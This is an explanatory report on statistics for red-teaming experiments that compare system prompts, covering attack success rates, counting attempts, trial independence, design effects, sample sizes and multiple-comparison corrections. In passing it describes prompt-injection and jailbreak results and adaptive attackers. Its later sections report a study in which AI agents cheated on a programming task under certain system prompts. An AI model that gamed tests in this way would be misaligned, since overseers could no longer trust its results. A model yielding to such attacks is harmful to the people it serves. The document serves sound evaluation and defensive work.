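# How to design red-teaming trials that compare prompt conditions: trial counts, turn limits and independent rounds

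## What a red-teaming trial measures

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it methodically, as an adversary would. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that, with generative AI, the term increasingly also covers deliberate attempts to provoke a model into undesired or incorrect responses. Red teams have traditionally described weaknesses, but more and more they also run many attacks and report the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. Developers and researchers cite these rates as evidence that one system is safer than another, or that a fix has helped. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that the rates often do not support such conclusions.

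Some of these comparisons test a single model under different instructions. A system prompt is the text a model receives before the user's first message, and a stricter one may make the model harder to subvert. In a test of this kind, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than it did for programmers who used it without a system prompt.

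### An invented experiment

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a language model and wants to know whether a stricter system prompt (prompt B) protects the assistant better than the current one (prompt A). The assistant is the target, and the two prompts are the prompt conditions.

The retailer's test team writes five attack goals. Each is a specific forbidden result, such as getting the assistant to reveal a confidential discount code. The attacker here is a second language model with fixed instructions, though a person could also fill this role. A turn is one message from the attacker and the assistant's reply. A trial is one attempt at one goal, starting from a blank conversation. It ends when the attacker succeeds or after three turns, and a trial that reaches this turn limit without success counts as a failure. A judge (a person, a written rule or another model) decides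 whether the attacker achieved the goal.

In each round, the attacker tries each of the five goals once under each prompt, for a total of ten trials. The team runs four rounds, which gives 20 trials for each prompt, and carries nothing over from one round to the next. The attacker succeeds in 9 of the 20 trials under prompt A and in 3 of the 20 under prompt B.

These terms are not standard across the field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, also defines a trial as one attempt, but calls the goal a "task" and the judge a "grader". Some papers use "round" for what this report calls a turn or an attempt. The unit matters more than the name because it determines what the team may count. Three turns in one conversation make one trial, since the attacker's second message depends on the reply to the first. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations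 Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the extreme case of an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last, and has still run only one trial.

### Observed rates and underlying probabilities

The attack success rate per trial was 45% under A and 15% under B. These rates describe forty completed conversations. The retailer cares about them only as a guide to how often attacks of this kind would succeed under each prompt if the team could run trials forever. That long-run share is the underlying success probability. Statisticians call it the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, and call the observed rate an estimate of it.

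An attack that works in one trial may fail in the next with nothing changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Success also varies by goal. Anthropic gives the example of a model that manages one task 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, so a single pass or failure on either is weak evidence of its success rate on that task. The probability of success for prompt A is therefore an average over five goals, some of which may be easy for the attacker and others nearly impossible.

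The average could cover only the five goals that the team happened to write, or all the goals that a real attacker might bring. For ordinary benchmarks, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the questions are themselves a sample, so two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The retailer should decide which average it wants before it calculates anything.

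Choosing between prompts requires a further step after estimating probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive statement (9 is more than 3) from an inferential claim about cases beyond those observed, and both from an evaluative claim that one option is superior. Better statistics help with the inferential claim but don't settle the evaluative one, since a medical treatment with a higher survival rate may still have bad side effects. Similarly, prompt B might resist attackers but also turn away honest customers, which the attack success rate would not measure.

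### Two-year and three-year survival

For comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a medical trial that randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or the standard one and follows them for three years. At the end, 65% of patients given the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those given the standard one. With enough patients, this is good evidence that the new treatment improves three-year survival.

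Suppose the researchers had instead compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. The comparison would be invalid because everyone alive after three years was also alive after two, so even a worthless drug would tend to look good. Enrolling more patients would not help, since the two survival rates measure different things and a larger study would only estimate the wrong difference more precisely.

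Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published red-teaming study that compared two attack methods using different numbers of attempts. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival on the same model. It effectively counted a goal as achieved by the new method if at least one of 392 responses succeeded, but it took only one response per goal for the rival. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The new method may well be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

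### What has to stay the same

A success probability depends on more than the system prompt. Kaur notes that harm rates in general depend on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same. The retailer can attribute the gap between 45% and 15% to the prompt only if both conditions use the same goals, attacker, turn limit, number of allowed attempts, sampling temperature and judge.

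Both prompts must be tested on the same goals because goals differ in difficulty, and nobody has a good way to calibrate them. The goals must also be real violations, or a high success rate will be weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that one study had classed as forbidden political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the stated policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

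The choice of attacker can affect results as much as anything on the defender's side. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which several AI models attacked the same unchanging target. The weakest attacker succeeded completely in 25% of its runs and the strongest in 85%. If the team upgraded its attacker between testing A and testing B, the change could create a false difference between them or hide a real one.

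The turn limit corresponds to the follow-up period in the medical trial. In a session with twenty human red-teamers, described in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), attacks took from one to 26 turns, with an average of 6.7. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), by Conley and Chang at the technology company Cisco, found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the same models in a different order, so changing the limit can change how models compare as well as their scores.

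Unlike a turn, each attempt starts afresh. The retailer's team counts each trial separately. It could instead have measured success within k attempts, which is the share of goals on which at least one of k trials succeeded (here k is four). The nine successes under prompt A give a per-trial rate of 45%, but success within four attempts would be 100% if they were spread over all five goals and 60% if they fell on only three.

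An attack success rate is nearly impossible to interpret without the number of attempts, because published rates rise sharply as attempts are repeated. VentureBeat reports that, in one setting without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives rates for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen.

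Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested its effect on attacks against two older open models with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests on which at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from practically zero to slightly above it, which is enough for an attacker with 49 attempts. So a mismatch in temperature might barely change the retailer's per-trial rates and still distort a comparison of success within many attempts.

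Setting the temperature to zero does not remove variation in a model's output, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance on testing AI from an international network of governments. The way a provider batches requests can still change the output. The guidance does not cover red teaming, but its advice to document such settings applies here unchanged.

The last part of a trial is the judge. NAAIMES advises evaluators to always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, so that they compare the outputs and not the judging. This is necessary but not quite enough, because the same judge can make more mistakes under one prompt than under the other.

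### When one success is enough

Much red teaming doesn't need any of this. One success that the team can reproduce is enough to show that an attacker can extract the discount code. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. A reproduced failure shows that the system is capable of the behavior, and Kaur points out that no number of clean trials can settle whether it is.

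Red teaming also finds kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on their work at Microsoft to argue, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that people have already defined. When a model gains a new ability, someone has to explore what could go wrong before anyone can write a benchmark for it.

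Both kinds of work appear in the published safety testing of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. For measurement, Anthropic ran an automated attacker on a suite of tasks, allowed it 400 calls to the target, and standardized on eight runs per model to get tighter error bars. Separately, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests looking for breaks. It reported 11 candidates, and reviewers then read the transcripts to assess each one. Dividing 11 by 6,500 would not give a success rate, because the testers adapted as they went and the requests were not separate trials.

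An existence proof cannot rank two prompts that have both failed. In the retailer's experiment, the attacker broke through under both A and B, so only a comparison of their failure rates could show that B is better.

### How far to trust twenty trials

Suppose the stricter prompt has no effect, and the attacker's true chance of success is 30% under both prompts. The team would expect six successes in each set of twenty trials, but chance variation would often produce more or fewer, just as twenty tosses of a fair coin often don't give ten heads. If the trials are independent, the two sets would differ by six or more successes, in either direction, in about one such experiment in eighteen.

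Reporting a difference based on such a fluke is a false positive. By convention, researchers usually accept a 5% risk of one when there is no real difference. The result of 9 against 3 is close to that threshold, and whether it passes depends on which test the team uses. A team that tries many rewordings and reports only the most impressive result will get false positives more than 5% of the time.

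The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a stated size if there is one, and small experiments have little power unless the difference is large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that if two control programs have success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials, the difference may be due to chance. Telling those rates apart with 80% power takes about 356 independent trials for each program. Changes in the rate of rare failures are even harder to detect. Kaur calculates that a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts has a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the retailer had found no significant difference between A and B, that would have been little reason to conclude that the two prompts were equally safe.

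A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in a result as a range, calculated so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. With twenty trials the range is wide. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of attacks on AI systems for healthcare, had 20 attacks in each of its smallest groups. An observed rate of 20% in such a group has an interval of roughly 8% to 42%, so the study treats those results as indicative only. The same method gives about 26% to 66% for the retailer's prompt A and 5% to 36% for prompt B. These ranges overlap, but that can happen even when the prompts differ, so comparing them requires an interval for the difference between their rates.

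## What makes trials and rounds independent

The calculations above treated the retailer's forty trials as independent. Trials are independent if, once the underlying success probabilities are fixed, the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Red-teaming trials can be dependent because something carries over from one to the next, such as an attacker's knowledge or a leftover file, or because several trials share something, such as a goal, that makes them tend to succeed or fail together.

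Carry-over between trials can shift the success rates and so create a false difference between prompts. Sharing a goal across trials does less harm because the rates stay correct on average, but the team gets less information than it would from the same number of independent trials.

### Attackers that learn

An attacker should adapt within a trial, but the trials aren't independent if it carries what it learned into the next one. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. Under this rule, the team can get a second trial only by rerunning the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing shared with the first run. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the statistics in their own favor by counting messages as trials.

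A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Kaur imagines a procedure that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses to prompts from a fixed list, assuming an unsafe model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000.

Some published studies count this way. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense against seven attack methods on 120 goals. One method makes three separate attempts at each goal. Another runs three streams of attack and refines each up to three times using feedback, for up to nine attempts per goal. With both methods, each goal enters the results once, as a success or a failure, so the sample size is 120 rather than 360 or 1,080.

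An attacker can be much more successful if it remembers its earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark in which one model gets up to 15 attempts to make another break a rule. They call each attempt a "round" and the sequence a "battle", which corresponds to a trial here. The target starts every round afresh, but the attacker normally keeps a record of what it tried and how the target replied. On three scenarios, attackers with this record won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without it won none of 36 with the same 15 attempts. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, and attackers without the record could have a true success rate of nearly 10% and still win none of 36, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

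In that benchmark, memory does not carry over from one battle to the next. If it carried over between the retailer's trials, and the team ran twenty trials of prompt A before testing prompt B, the attacker would start on B with twenty trials of experience, and B would look weaker than it is. Running more trials in the same order would not correct this.

To keep an AI attacker's trials independent, the team can start each one in a new session with a new seed and no access to earlier logs. Human attackers remember earlier trials, so the team can assign different people to prompts A and B at random, or have everyone attack both prompts, with half starting on A and half on B. The team itself can also carry knowledge between rounds. If it reads the transcripts of round one and improves the attacker's instructions before round two, the two rounds no longer test the same attacker.

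### Targets that remember

Whether the target remembers earlier attempts also affects the results. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues let the target keep the conversation between attempts. The attacker won 31 of 54 battles against a target that started afresh each time and 17 of 54 against one that remembered. In both cases the attacker's instructions described a target without memory, which was wrong in the second case. With instructions that suited a target with memory, the attacker won only 8 of 54.

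Most of the fall in wins from 31 to 17 came from one of the three scenarios, where they dropped from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two combined, wins fell from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. Memory helped these targets, but how much it helped depended heavily on the task, and it might hurt targets elsewhere.

If the retailer's assistant keeps notes on customers and every trial uses the same test account, notes from earlier trials may make the assistant more likely to refuse that account's requests. Later trials would then fail for reasons unrelated to the system prompt. Each trial needs a new account and an empty memory. If the team wants to study attacks that build up over several visits, it should treat one customer's whole series of visits as the trial and start the next trial with a new customer.

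### Leftover files

Anthropic points out that agents, meaning models that can use tools to act, change their environment as they work. These changes may remain outside the conversation. If the retailer's assistant issues a refund in one trial, it may read a different order record in the next.

In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) ran about 10,000 trials to see which of 37 system prompts led agents to cheat on a programming task. Each trial ran in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, with no network connection or shared storage. The system destroyed the container afterward. The file that made cheating possible had a different name in every trial.

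The containers keep leftovers from one trial out of the next, which partly justifies Mouzouni's description of each trial as an independent observation. But the trials may still be related, because all the tasks came from just ten simple programming functions and an agent may behave similarly whenever it meets the same one.

### The order of the conditions

Trials that run at about the same time share the same conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that success rates on coding tasks seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic. Anthropic observed this informally and had not measured it. Providers can also change a model or its default settings. If the retailer tested prompt A on Monday and prompt B on Tuesday, it could not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the day.

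The remedy is to mix the conditions. In each round, the team can take the five goals in random order, run both prompts back to back on each goal, and toss a coin to decide which prompt goes first. A slow afternoon then affects A and B about equally. Spreading the rounds over several days, as Anthropic recommends for public coding tests, also keeps the result from depending on one unusual day.

Shuffling the order of conditions protects a comparison less when it is done in large blocks. In the attacker-memory experiment, Jain and colleagues shuffled eight large jobs rather than the 72 individual battles, so a temporary problem with a provider could have affected mostly one condition. Such a problem is unlikely to explain 13 wins against none, but it could easily produce a difference of a few percentage points.

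Separate rounds also let researchers check for drift. Jain and colleagues ran another experiment in three batches, and against one target the attacker won 6, 8 and then 10 of the 30 battles in each batch. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time, so the rise is weak evidence of drift. With only 30 battles per batch, the check would detect only large changes.

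### Identical replies

Resetting everything can create the opposite problem, in which every trial is the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, collected 100 responses to each harmful request to measure success within 100 attempts. In one part of the study, they found that they had sent the same text every time to a model with its temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. The responses differed only because of how the server grouped requests, so the researchers had in effect recorded one attempt 100 times. Reading the transcripts would not have exposed the mistake, because each response was a genuine output of the model. The researchers raised the temperature and reran the whole experiment.

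As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of draws, then taking the median over all goals. After the repair, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low value suggests a possible error but doesn't prove one, because a working safety filter may return the same refusal every time. A high value doesn't prove independence, since two refusals that differ by one word count as distinct.

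If the retailer's attacker and assistant both behaved identically in every round, twenty trials per prompt would give it only five independent trials. The retailer can avoid this by using a new seed for each trial and a temperature above zero, preferably the temperature it will use with customers.

### The design effect

Even with these precautions, trials on the same goal will tend to have similar results because some goals are easier than others. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this clustering as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between goals. It is 0 if all goals are equally hard and 1 if each goal either always succeeds or always fails. If half the goals have a success probability of 66% and the other half 34%, ρ is about 0.1. With 80% and 20%, it is 0.36.

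Suppose the team runs m trials on each goal, and a single outcome has variance σ². If the trials were independent, the average for one goal would have variance σ²/m. Correlation adds a term for every pair of trials, which raises the variance to

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

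With 10 trials per goal and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A team that runs 200 trials on 20 goals therefore gets as much information as it would from about 105 independent trials, and its margin of error is about 38% wider than it would be if all 200 were independent. With 25 trials per goal, the design effect rises to 3.4.

Repeating a goal brings diminishing returns, because all its trials together can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent trials, which is ten when ρ = 0.1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found much higher correlations when language models rated the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

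For attack goals, a ρ of 0.1 may be too low. Jain and colleagues ran 50 battles on each of their 21 scenarios using a small open model. The attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine. Applying the standard formula to their counts gives a ρ of about 0.63 and a design effect of about 32, so the 1,050 battles provide about as much evidence about new scenarios as 33 independent battles would. A team whose goals are more alike would have a smaller design effect.

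Goals can also form clusters if the team writes them from a template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varied between random sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, compared with about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule. The correlation within rules was about 0.9, and the design effect was about 40.

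Ten rewordings of one attack goal are probably closer to the mathematics variants than to the programming tasks. The best remedy is to write goals separately. If that isn't possible, the team should record which goals share a template and treat the template as the cluster, so that m counts all the trials based on it.

### The same goals or new ones

The design effect applies when the tested goals are a sample used to estimate an average that covers new goals. A formula in Qiu shows why by multiplying the uncertainty due to differences between sources by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources tested and T is the number that exist. When the test includes every source, that uncertainty drops to zero.

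If the retailer cares only about its five goals, it has tested all of them, so differences in difficulty add no uncertainty to the average and all twenty trials count in full. If it wants to know about any goal a real attacker might bring, T is very large, the factor is close to 1, and the design effect applies.

Further rounds on the same goals cannot change this. After a hundred rounds, the team would know the success rates for its five goals quite precisely but almost nothing about a sixth. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares a similar mistake in prompting studies to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology. For example, a researcher might test people on a handful of words, analyze the results as if those were the only words of interest, and then draw conclusions about words in general.

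Clustering affects a comparison between prompts less than it affects a single success rate. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered 120 prompts five times. With 20 answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent answers when comparing one group of prompts with another. The study did not apply this correction when comparing the models, because all four had answered the same prompts and the differences between prompts largely canceled out. This should narrow the uncertainty, whereas the usual design effect would have widened it.

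The retailer gets the same benefit by testing A and B on the same goals. But a prompt may help with some goals and not others. When Jain and colleagues added a paragraph about untrustworthy content to their targets' prompts, the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 45 to none in one scenario and stayed at 18 of 45 in another. The average benefit over new goals depends on how many resemble the first scenario, and a team can learn that only by testing more goals. The team should then treat each goal, rather than each trial, as the independent unit when it calculates the confidence interval for the difference.

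### Prompts and responses as units

Kaur gives an example of a report that does not make the unit clear, the model card (a published summary of test results) for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2% (95% confidence interval: 0.33% to 3.09%).

The testers drew five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. Dividing the four prompts that produced harmful responses by the 1,640 responses gives 0.24%, but this is the rate per response only if each of those prompts produced exactly one harmful response. If all five responses to each were harmful, the rate would be 20 in 1,640, or 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts produced harmful responses about half the time, so the true rate is probably between these two figures.

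The rate per prompt is relevant when an attacker can try five times, and the rate per response is relevant when a user asks once. Readers can calculate only the rate per prompt, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Kaur recommends that evaluators count successes and trials in the same unit, say how many responses they drew for each prompt, and report either ρ or the effective sample size.

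## How many trials are needed to detect a difference

The number of trials needed depends mainly on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. A few dozen trials per prompt are usually enough to detect a drop in the attack success rate from 60% to 20%, but detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes several thousand. A team can use a short formula to calculate the number for any pair of rates before running any trials.

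### The sample-size formula

Suppose the attacker's true chance of success is p₁ under prompt A and p₂ under prompt B, and the team runs n independent trials of each. A single trial with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks as success becomes very rare or nearly certain. Averaging n trials divides this variance by n. The two sets of trials are independent, so the variance of the difference between their observed rates is the sum of the two variances:

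[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n.

The square root of this is the standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically strays from the true one.

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of that line about half the time, and the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for n gives the formula:

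n per condition = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. For the retailer's rates of 45% and 15%, the sum in brackets is 0.375 and the squared difference is 0.09. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.375 / 0.09 = 32.7, or 33 trials per prompt. Raising the power to 90% would change 0.84 to 1.28 and increase the number of trials by about a third.

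| True rate under A | True rate under B | Trials per prompt, by the formula | Trials per prompt for Fisher's exact test (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20 | 28 |
| 45% | 15% | 33 | 42 |
| 50% | 30% | 91 | 103 |
| 20% | 10% | 197 | 219 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 | 474 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 5,065 |

All the figures are for 5% two-sided significance and 80% power. The formula treats the observed rates as normally distributed, which is only roughly true when there are few trials. The last column adds a standard correction for Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on that approximation. The correction adds 40% more trials to the smallest experiment in the table but less than 10% to the largest. Some calculators use a version of the formula that pools the two rates, so their answers may differ by a few trials.

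Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. A given proportional reduction in the attack success rate therefore takes more trials to detect when the rate is already low. To detect a halving of the rate, a team needs roughly 47 divided by the higher rate, which is about 470 trials per prompt at 10% and 4,700 at 1%.

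### Choosing the two rates

The team doesn't know the true rates that the formula requires, but it can estimate p₁ from a small pilot of the current prompt. For p₂, it should use the rate that corresponds to the smallest improvement that would change its decision. If the retailer would adopt prompt B only when it cut the rate from 45% to 25% or lower, the formula gives 86 trials per prompt.

Taking both rates from the experiment that prompted the question would be a mistake. The retailer noticed prompt B because the observed gap was large, and gaps noticed for their size tend to be larger than the true ones. If the team planned for 45% against 15% but the true rates were 45% and 25%, its 33 trials per prompt would detect the difference less than half the time.

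The team also has to choose between a two-sided and a one-sided test. A one-sided test can detect only an improvement and needs about 21% fewer trials. But a stricter prompt can backfire, and a team that wants to detect that should use the two-sided test. The team should choose before seeing the results, since switching to a one-sided test afterward doubles the risk of a false positive in the direction of the observed difference.

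All these figures are for independent trials. If trials cluster by goal, the team has to allow for the design effect. Running both prompts on the same goals also changes the calculation.

### Very small experiments

With few enough trials, no result can be significant, as Fisher's exact test shows. The test holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates the probability that a random split between the two conditions would be at least as lopsided as the observed one. This probability is the p-value, and it has to be below 0.05 for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

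Suppose the team runs three trials per prompt, and the attacker succeeds in all three under prompt A and none under prompt B. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six trials succeed, and two of them are this lopsided, one in each direction. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. No result with three trials per prompt is more extreme, so the experiment cannot produce a significant difference even if prompt B is a perfect defense.

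| Trials per prompt | Fewest successes under A that differ significantly from none under B | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | impossible | – |
| 4 | 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.027 |

Six successes under one prompt and none under the other are enough to show a significant difference, however many trials the team runs. Even when the prompts really differ, the results can fall short of the minimum needed for significance by chance. If the attacker succeeds half the time under A and never under B, a team running ten trials per prompt has only a 62% chance of finding a significant difference.

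The retailer's 20 trials per prompt meet this minimum but are still too few. Its result of 9 successes against 3 gives p = 0.08 on Fisher's test. If the true rates were 45% and 15%, an experiment of this size would reach significance on this test only 44% of the time.

### What published designs could detect

Kaur's analysis of eight public test sets found that AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. At those rates, AdvBench should produce about five harmful responses before the improvement and between two and three after it, so chance easily hides the difference. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has an 18.7% chance of detecting the same fall, and the eight sets range from 14.9% to 59.3%.

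These percentages match a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, the figures for AdvBench and HarmBench would be roughly 15% and 13%. Kaur finds that 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test. The same prompt sets have more power when failures are common, and half of them have adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%. They can also be large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate but far too small to compare two models.

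At higher success rates, a small experiment can be adequate, but a single trial may decide whether the result is significant. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested attacks on AI agents in 20 scenarios per condition. Attacks placed earlier in the agent's work succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 for later ones (p = 0.023). A comparison of two attack wordings gave 12 of 20 against 5 of 20 (p = 0.054). Only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level, although the two differ by one success and provide nearly the same evidence.

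Rashidi calculated that detecting a true gap of 60% against 25% would take 28 trials per condition, and that 20 trials gave about 67% power. Both figures come from the formula above, but the study used Fisher's test, which would need about 36. They also hold only if the true gap equals the observed one. If the true rates were 60% and 35%, the formula would give 59 trials per condition. More trials would have cost very little here, since all 460 trials in the study cost less than 36 cents in total. Adding trials with human attackers would cost more.

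Some researchers accept low power for small effects because they expect large ones. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents with persistent memory, ran 40 trials per condition to test defenses that remove a capability the attack needs. For each model, the success rate changed either by at most 2.5 percentage points or by at least 97.5. The study reports a power of only 0.21 to distinguish 0% from 10%, so its null results cannot rule out moderate effects. The agents also ran at temperature zero, so the trials show how stable a condition's result is but may miss variation between sessions or providers.

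A different calculation appears in Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They generated 384 distinct attacks, enough to estimate a single success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This is a common way to choose a sample size, but it doesn't answer the question of how many trials a comparison needs. Two conditions with 384 single trials each would have just under 80% power to tell 55% from 45%. A margin of error of 5 points on each rate therefore corresponds to a detectable difference of about 10. (Freenor and colleagues also repeated each attack 50 times, which makes the rate for each attack more precise.)

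Kaur recommends that every report state the smallest difference the evaluation was designed to detect, the power to detect it, and whether the test was one-sided. That difference should be chosen in advance. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a null result is evidence against a difference or was almost inevitable even if a difference existed.

### Comparing many prompts

Suppose the retailer tests ten stricter prompts against prompt A, and none of them has an effect. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The comparisons are somewhat dependent because they all use prompt A, but the risk is still far above 5%.

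The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each must reach p < 0.005, and the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. The z value for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.81, so each comparison needs about 70% more trials. To detect 45% against 15%, the formula gives 56 trials per prompt instead of 33. With 37 comparisons, the number is roughly double the original 33. Since every comparison uses prompt A, the team can recover some of the lost power by running extra trials of A alone.

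Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. With ten comparisons, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied the method to nine language models' published scores on a 14,042-question knowledge test. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, and by a simple calculation each would have been significant without correction. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and results for individual questions might have allowed a more powerful test.

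Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the results the team declares significant. In the usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the team again sorts the p-values. For ten comparisons, it finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k/10 × 0.05, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. This method is better suited to a search for promising prompts that the team will test again than to a final decision about which prompt protects customers.

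Mouzouni's study tested 37 system prompts with about 50 trials each. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 cheated in 0–2% of trials under the baseline prompt. Under three prompts that presented the programming task as a kind of game, they cheated in 38–40%, 32–34% and 22% of trials. All three results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 37 comparisons, which requires p < 0.00135. A fourth prompt, which told the agent to check for hidden files, led to cheating in 18% of trials, but this result was not significant after correction (corrected p = 0.097).

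That fourth result was 9 cheating trials in 50 against none at baseline, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0026. One more cheating trial would have made it significant after correction. The observed result is also not significant under Holm's method, but it is significant at a false discovery rate of 5%. The same prompt produced rates of 4% to 13% on three other models. Mouzouni reasonably treats this as a lead to follow up with a larger experiment.

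The correction also depends on which comparisons the team counts. Mouzouni corrected for 37 prompts on one model, but the study tested all 37 on five models, making 185 combinations. Correcting for all of them would require p < 0.00027. The two strongest results would still pass easily, but the third, at 11 of 50 against none, would not.

Nine of the study's 12 groups of prompts had no detectable effect, but as Mouzouni says, these null results can exclude only large effects. Mouzouni estimates that 50 trials per prompt gave about 30% power to detect a cheating rate of 5% against a baseline of zero, which appears much too high. Fisher's test gives a significant result only if at least six of the 50 trials show cheating, against none at baseline, and a true rate of 5% produces that many only about 4% of the time. The same calculation reproduces the power of 0.21 in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*.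 Power reaches roughly 80% only at a true rate of about 15%, or nearly 25% with the Bonferroni correction.

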